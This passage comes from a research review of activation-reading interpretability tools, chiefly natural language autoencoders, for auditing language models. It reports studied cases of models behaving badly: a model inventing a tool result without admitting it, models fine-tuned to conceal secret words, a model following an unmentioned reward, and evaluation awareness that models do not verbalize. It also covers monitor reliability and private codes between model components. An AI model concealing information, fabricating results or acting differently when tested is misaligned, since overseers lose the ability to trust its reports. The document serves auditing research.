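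Text inversion therefore probably explains much of the readers' success on questions about the input, but not how they recover secrets that exist only in a model's weights. This does not settle whether readers help with ordinary behaviour.

### No gain over reading the transcript

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

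The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a labelled SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions compared with using the transcript alone, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

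The tools' outputs sometimes helped Opus, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why the same kinds of tools had worked on models with planted secrets. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the transcript.

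The study covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, and anyone with access to the model could run that edit without the tools. The tools might be more useful where no such experiment exists, but nobody can check their answers there, so their failure on checkable cases is a bad sign.

The researchers also used the experiments to train models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Training made the predictions much better, including on prompts from a different source, and the models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus reading the same transcripts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did after the same training. When the researchers trained models to write free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones,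 because they often included specific predictions that were wrong.

### Controls for an activation reader

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an activation oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or in deployment". It repeated the question with the options reversed and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. It also compared the scores the oracle gave to the two words, which is more informative than recording only the word it wrote. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "no" by default. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC, which measures how well its scores separate the two classes, was 0.83.

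The auditor should also give the transcript and the question to a capable model without the activations. If its answers are just as accurate, the oracle has added nothing. A stricter baseline is a copy of the subject model trained on the same questions as the oracle, but with the text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found that the copy performed similarly to the oracle, though they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. For a fair comparison, the oracle also needs enough activations. When they asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than the subject model scored when reading the full text.

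Another control keeps the words fixed and changes the activations. The auditor can take activations from the same sentence after two different openings, one of which suggests a test, and check whether the oracle's answer changes. The oracle could still recover information about the opening through text inversion, so it is better to keep the whole transcript fixed and change the subject model, as Torrielli and colleagues did. The auditor should also try activations from an unrelated text. If the oracle gives the same answer, it is probably relying on the question or its own priors.

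Repeating the question can filter out some guesses. On the secret-word task, requiring at least eight of ten sampled answers to agree raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) recommends having the oracle score each possible answer when the auditor can list them in advance, and using agreement over 20 samples when the answer is free text. Agreement does not protect against bias, since an oracle biased toward "no" could give that answer every time. A long answer may also mix true and false claims, so the auditor has to check each claim.

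*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words, so a negative answer doesn't prove that the concept is absent. If an oracle answers "no" when asked whether a model suspects it is being tested, an auditor can check whether the oracle is missing that suspicion by asking the same question about activations from texts where the model clearly had reason to suspect a test.

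As with a probe, even a correct "yes" would not show that the suspicion affected the model's behavior. Showing this requires an experiment, such as removing the signs of a test from the prompt or steering against the suspicion.

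## Training a model to describe activations without labelled answers

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a test that works on any activation, whereas other activation readers need known answers. The verbalizer describes the activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must have carried information about the activation.

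Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic. They credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with independently proposing a similar design in 2023, and they learned while writing their paper that Slava Chalnev had developed nearly the same method. Chalnev's version, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, also trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor together after initial supervised training. Anthropic's team applied the idea to much larger models and tested it as an auditing tool.

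### The round trip

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model. The researchers prompt it to write four or five short snippets describing an activation. They scale the activation vector to a fixed length and insert it at a placeholder token in the prompt, as with other activation readers.

The reconstructor is also a copy of the subject model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. Its prompt presents the description as a summary of some text. The researchers take the reconstructor's activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector. This step is necessary because the model's activations on a description lie in a different region of activation space from its activations on the original text.

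If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and z a description that V writes for the activation h, the loss is the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so only its direction matters. Suppose that h is [0.6, 0.8], and that the reconstructor turns one description into [0.8, 0.6] and another into [1, 0]. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so the first description is much better by this measure.

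Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. An NLA that rebuilt the mean every time would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.4 and the NLA's average error is 0.12, the FVE is 0.7.

The two models learn in different ways. For the reconstructor, training is ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the correct output. The verbalizer can't learn like this because its output is a series of sampled words, and the error can't flow back through the sampling. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative error as its reward:

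r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖².

For the open models, the researchers sample a group of descriptions of the same activation and train the verbalizer to make those with above-average rewards more likely. In the example, the rewards are −0.08 and −0.80, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first description. The researchers update the verbalizer and the reconstructor separately, using the same batch of descriptions. The verbalizer's update uses the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, and the reconstructor's update doesn't change the verbalizer.

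### Where the readable text comes from

The loss does not require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation. Gibberish would receive the full reward if the reconstructor could decode it. An untrained copy of the subject model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation as input. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

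Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to write Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

Claude's prompt largely determines the form of the explanations. In it, the researchers ask Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a passage is cut off, to list the four or five features most useful for predicting the next words, and to finish with one about the final token. For a passage cut off partway through "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude's last item was that the text had to complete the name. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and adds unknown biases.

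The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains that shrink as training continues, since the FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. To keep the text readable during this stage, the researchers penalise the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-started version, V₀. Training maximises the average of

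r(h, z) − β KL(V ‖ V₀),

where KL measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of V₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Claude's summaries came as short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and this style lasted through training. The quality of the writing still fell steadily, because nothing rewarded it directly.

An NLA could also achieve a low loss by copying the original text. NLAs sometimes quote it, but they can't reproduce all of it because their descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

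### Changing only the warm start

If the warm start sets the form, changing Claude's text should change the NLA's descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this by using Anthropic's code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the text that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one run, the researchers ended each of Claude's explanations with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose an opinion that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold, so if the sentence had survived training, it would have shown that Claude can easily make another model appear to hold a view. After the warm start, the verbalizer added the sentence to every description. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of 780 iterations.

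In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". The references to Carthage were harder to separate from the useful content, but they disappeared almost as fast. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection. The references probably disappeared because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so praise for Carthage took up space that the verbalizer could have used to help the reconstructor.

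In one run, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and check each claim against the corresponding text.

| Warm-start text | Final FVE | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the NLA that started from false text rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal one, though almost none of its claims were true. Before reinforcement learning, a reconstructor trained on the false text had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on Claude's normal explanations. Reinforcement learning also improved the normal NLA's reconstructions, but it made the descriptions less truthful.

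The researchers offer two explanations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even when told to lie, and this may have been enough. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's explanations, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. If it tended to make up similar origins for similar crafts, the reconstructor could use "Portuguese fishing villages" as a code for them.

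The results suggest that reinforcement learning removes wording that doesn't help the reconstructor, but does little to correct false claims that help it. The warm start can therefore set the layout and subject matter of the descriptions, but even if its examples are true, the final descriptions may not be.

These runs used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were correct much more often, 64% of the time for a text's theme and 24% of the time for details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's in the table, so FVE is a poor guide to which model's NLA makes more correct claims.

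Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point with a philosophical argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation represents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this gap in a released NLA. The NLA's reconstructor could always match a description to the right activation, but it barely preferred the description to a copy with one false claim.

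### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on every task, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an auditor needs one.

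A fault in the training of Opus 4.6 provides better evidence. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

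This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with the data could confirm the finding without trusting the NLA. An activation reader might have revealed the same clue, but only if someone had thought to ask it about the user's native language.

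The researchers also checked some of the NLA's descriptions against another interpretability method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, showed that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

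If NLA training teaches a general skill at reading activations, a trained verbalizer should be a good starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four points in training and fine-tuned them on LatentQA's questions. All four outperformed a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the LatentQA training. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the verbalizer from just after the warm start sometimes did better than later ones. Starting from a form of context prediction often worked as well and took less compute, so there is little reason to train an NLA as preparation for an oracle.

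### Editing a description to steer the model

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so a researcher can edit a description and test whether the edit has the expected effect on the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

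The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference at the line break. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

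Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", Δ might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention the kind of answer being measured. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and built a steering vector from the difference. This vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did.

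Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest the weaker reading that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The altered state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs. The weaker reading is safer because the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edit into a vector with a suitable effect, but is less informative about whether the original description was accurate. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

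### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic has mainly used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness (a model's suspicion that it is being tested) that the model doesn't write down. For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers flagged the transcript if at least one did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

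Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 suspects a test, so the researchers changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower its suspicion. They then checked whether the rate of flagged transcripts changed as expected.

- **Tests and real use.** The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed their use for training.
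- **Steering.** The researchers made a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the rate and steering away from it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

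The percentages are useful for comparing conditions but hard to interpret on their own. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a test-related description at only 0.6% of tokens would flag 26% of transcripts. The measure also missed cases on the blackmail evaluation, where the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

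Šekrst and Geld object that all three results would look the same if the activations represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. This is a serious problem for the claim that the model holds such a belief. One of the descriptions counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model could represent that format without concluding anything about its situation. The results support the claim that NLAs detect something that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that it is suspicion or that it changes what the model does.

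A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model answering a follow-up question can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and a deceptive model might lie. The NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation and is rewarded in training for conveying its contents. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers present them partly as speculation.

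### Wider inputs and a reward for true claims

NLAs require a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The NLA also reads only one layer at one position, and many of the claims in its descriptions are false.

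Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked on all of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Qwen3-8B. Mossing was also one of the original NLA researchers. The pair first built tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers.

Some of these tests cover facts that the subject model can't reliably report, such as the age group of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, or the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers asked Qwen about each fact in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the NLA's descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself. This is evidence against the text-inversion objection. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would have less need for the NLA.

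Another test checks whether a judge can tell from the NLA's description if a black square caused Qwen's mistake. The researchers give Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong answer in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, they run it again without the square to find out whether the square was responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions, but their judge only had to report whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

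In the third test, a tool that Qwen needs is broken, and Qwen makes up a result without admitting it. The NLA succeeds if its description indicates that the result is invented, for example with the phrase "mock license records".

Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same position, instead of layer 24 alone, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. This made the NLA better at detecting concepts they had added at layer 12 and at naming secret words that were easier to read from early layers. It did about as well or better on the other tests. They also added a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions to the verbalizer's input, with weights that the NLA learned during training. This improved the estimates of when a book was written and made little difference on other tests.

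Giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations directly made its descriptions copy more of the text. They repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the 12-activation NLA reached about 0.8. Much of a high FVE could therefore come from copying recent words, although the researchers found no sign that copying made this NLA less useful on their tests.

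An NLA can process long transcripts with less compute by describing the average of the activations over a window of tokens. The best window width depends on how widely the information is spread. Information about secret words appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted it. Signs of fabrication were present throughout the invented passage, so a wider window helped until it extended beyond the passage. Training the NLA on averages as well as single activations improved its descriptions of wide windows.

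The last change was a reward for true claims. After 500 iterations of ordinary training, the researchers trained for 50 more with Opus 4.8 giving each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and added

β(s − 5)/4

to the reward. They chose β so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in rewards. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

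Rewarding accuracy throughout training taught the verbalizer to be vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version rewarded for accuracy throughout wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but would fit many other texts. When the reward was used just in a short final stage, descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

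A more basic limitation is that the judge neither rewards nor penalises claims about the model's inner state. It checks claims against the text and several sampled continuations. Auditors most need to trust the claims about inner state, and the reward leaves these as unreliable as before. It may even encourage the verbalizer to focus more on the text at the expense of anything else.

### When longer training makes an NLA worse

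Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved greatly in the first 100 iterations. After that, detection of secret words and added concepts kept improving for most of the run, while scores for judging the effect of the black square and estimating a blogger's age stayed flat. The NLA became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems, even though its reconstructions were still improving.

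The flat scores may mean that the activations contain little more of the relevant information. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the declines occur because the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces information that is useful to an auditor with information that does more to rebuild the activation. Because the version with the highest FVE may not be the best for a particular purpose, someone training an NLA should save versions along the way and test them for that purpose.

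### Describing how two models differ

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning changed in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by running the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracting one activation from the other, and having an NLA describe the result. They used the NLAs Anthropic had released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These NLAs had trained only on whole activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference.

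The researchers first tested the NLA on word analogies. They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the NLA would write "queen". Across about 30,000 combinations, it named the right word 80% to 87% of the time when they used activations from the words themselves, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Some correct answers might have come from association with the added word, such as "queen" from "woman". But when the added word alone never led the NLA to the answer, it still succeeded 77% to 82% of the time.

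An NLA also has to work on the fine-tuned model, or every comparison would require training a new NLA. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, light fine-tuning barely reduced the FVE and sometimes raised it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the FVE fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The NLA was useless on a coding version of Qwen that had trained on more than 5 trillion additional tokens.

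The main test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used only prompts that gave no hint of the word, and the NLAs recovered it for most of the models. The best activations to read were usually those in the formatting and system prompt, before the user's message began, so an auditor could find the word without having the model generate any text. As a control, the researchers counted how often the NLA named each secret word for the wrong model. This was rare for most words, but the NLA mentioned "book" for every wrong model, so its success with that word is weak evidence that it detected the secret.

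The NLAs did less well on a broader kind of change. An agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in three versions of Qwen that had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Its answers averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training and combines several simpler tools. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

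The form of the descriptions was part of the problem. They tended to open with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent took the repeated labels as the main finding. The warm-start prompt had asked Claude to describe information useful for predicting the next word, which includes genre and format, but these distract someone trying to find out what fine-tuning changed.

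The researchers trained two of the NLAs further on differences, with a bonus whenever a description contained the correct word. They used six of the secret-keeping models and some of the analogies for training, and tested the NLAs on seven other secret-keeping models. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the model's own secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen result shows that an NLA can learn to describe differences better, but this stage needs labelled answers, because the bonus depends on knowing the secret words in advance.

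## Checking activation descriptions for false claims

An NLA's reconstruction score applies to a whole description, which usually contains several claims, so readers can't use the score to tell which claims to believe. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text gives "Jonn Hart" as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the passage is about someone's real name, but then gives three wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell).

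### Why a false detail can cost nothing

The NLA loss measures the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, so a false claim lowers the reward only if it increases that distance. Denamganaï measured the effect of small edits in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras's theorem gives a good estimate of the new error:

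√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees.

The edit therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average Denamganaï measured for edits that changed a single claim. Substituting the description of a different activation added 23.86 degrees.

Some false claims even help the reconstructor, which may be how the NLA that started from false text rebuilt activations so well.

Šekrst and Geld build a general argument on this by separating the words that identify an activation from the words that characterise it. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use the first part to identify which activation to rebuild. The second part is what an auditor wants to know, but it may add nothing to the reconstruction. If so, deleting it, or replacing it with the claim that the model is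 estimating the reader's social class, would leave the score unchanged. If the second part does affect the score, it is rewarded for moving the reconstruction in the right direction, whether or not it is true.

One objection is that characterising words sometimes have the effect they should. For example, steering with the change from "reward" to "penalty" altered the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence there came from the steering experiment, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, but their argument shows only that a false characterisation can score well. How often this happens would have to be measured.

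### Which claims are more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims by running their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the NLA's descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text. Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the text did not mention.

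The researchers also described each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims about the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers had applied the same rule to a case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculation tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. However, a verbalizer can also repeat a claim regardless of the activation it is describing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found an NLA that mentioned "book" for every model they used as a control.

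The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to judge a single claim in a single description. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order would appear if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim is to the subject of the text.

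Two studies found that longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims, though it might be expected to if true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that it rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims.

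These findings may not conflict, because the two groups used different subject models and different judges. Lek and colleagues' judge also read only the text before the activation, so it could have marked correct claims about the model's upcoming text as unsupported, but that would not explain the invented names.

A description can still be very informative about a text even when most of its claims are false. A judge that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

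### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit used a score r that is 0 when the reconstruction is no closer to its own activation than to unrelated ones, and 1 when it is perfect. A language model changed one specific claim in a description z to an alternative, giving z′, and left everything else alone. The claim passed if the fall in score,

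r(z) − r(z′),

exceeded a threshold.

On web text, the descriptions from the released Qwen NLA scored 0.84 on average. Of the 1,517 claims tested, 4.2% passed at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. A true claim can also have no effect on the reconstruction, so these percentages don't measure how many claims were true. Dingeto treats the pass rate as a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it detected topics known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time.

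Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Probes on single activations had a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general subject. If a detail is missing, the verbalizer can only omit it or guess, and the loss does not discourage guessing.

This kind of audit is easy to get wrong. One model Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68% of the time. Its invalid edits usually rewrote the surrounding words as well, which made claims appear to matter about seven times as much as they did. The model used for the final audit made valid edits 99% of the time.

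The reconstruction score is also easy to game, because someone who wanted to include a false claim could usually find one that barely lowered the score. In an experiment on the much smaller Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word kept the score highest. The score fell 87% less than it did with a random false word.

### Identifying an activation and getting it right

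Denamganaï compared two tasks that are easy to confuse: identifying which activation a description belongs to, and telling a true description of an activation from a slightly false one. For both, Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then picked the candidate whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation.

For each of 40 conversations, the first task compared the correct description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons. The second task compared it with copies in which a single claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

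A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the reconstructor's error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as replacing a claim with a false one.

The judge had one advantage over a human reader, because it had access to the real activation. But Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true, and for this model the assumption is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims. The experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor is barely sensitive to a changed claim, but weaker evidence about how well it separates true claims from false ones.

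Dingeto's audit and Denamganaï's experiment are both single-author preprints that tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA for this model had the highest rate of unsupported claims among the four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues examined, so NLAs for larger models may do better.

### Whether the two halves develop a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could come to use words with meanings that only they share. Dingeto found this in a synthetic setting where every fact was known. The subject model was a small transformer trained on stories made from a template with five slots. Dingeto took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and the ending, so the activation could not contain those last two.

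In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and its score was 0.94. The table shows what happened when Dingeto changed each claim.

| Word in the description | Correct word | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

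The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. The reconstructor apparently used "market" as a code for something other than a market setting. Similar codes appeared in all five runs that used standard training.

To check that the codes were private, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse overall.

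Researchers have found little sign that released or production NLAs use a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. For the Qwen NLA, Denamganaï found that the loss from an outside model's paraphrase was typically 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description, although it exceeded 25% for 5% of the paraphrases. In Dingeto's test of the released Qwen NLA, paraphrasing preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words preserved only 4%.

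These tests rule out a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss the kind that Dingeto found. A faithful paraphrase or French translation of "Mia at the market" still puts her at a market, so a reconstructor that had learned to treat markets as forests could continue to do so.

Swapping the reconstructor is a better test. Anurin (2026), as summarised by Denamganaï, came closest to this on released NLAs by giving one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. That reconstructor could still use them, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Private meanings could explain that loss, but so could ordinary differences between the models. In the Qwen NLA, changing specific claims rarely affects the reconstruction, which is some evidence against private meanings there. A code in the wording of these NLAs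 looks unlikely, but private meanings remain possible.

### Flow-NLA, a different reconstruction task

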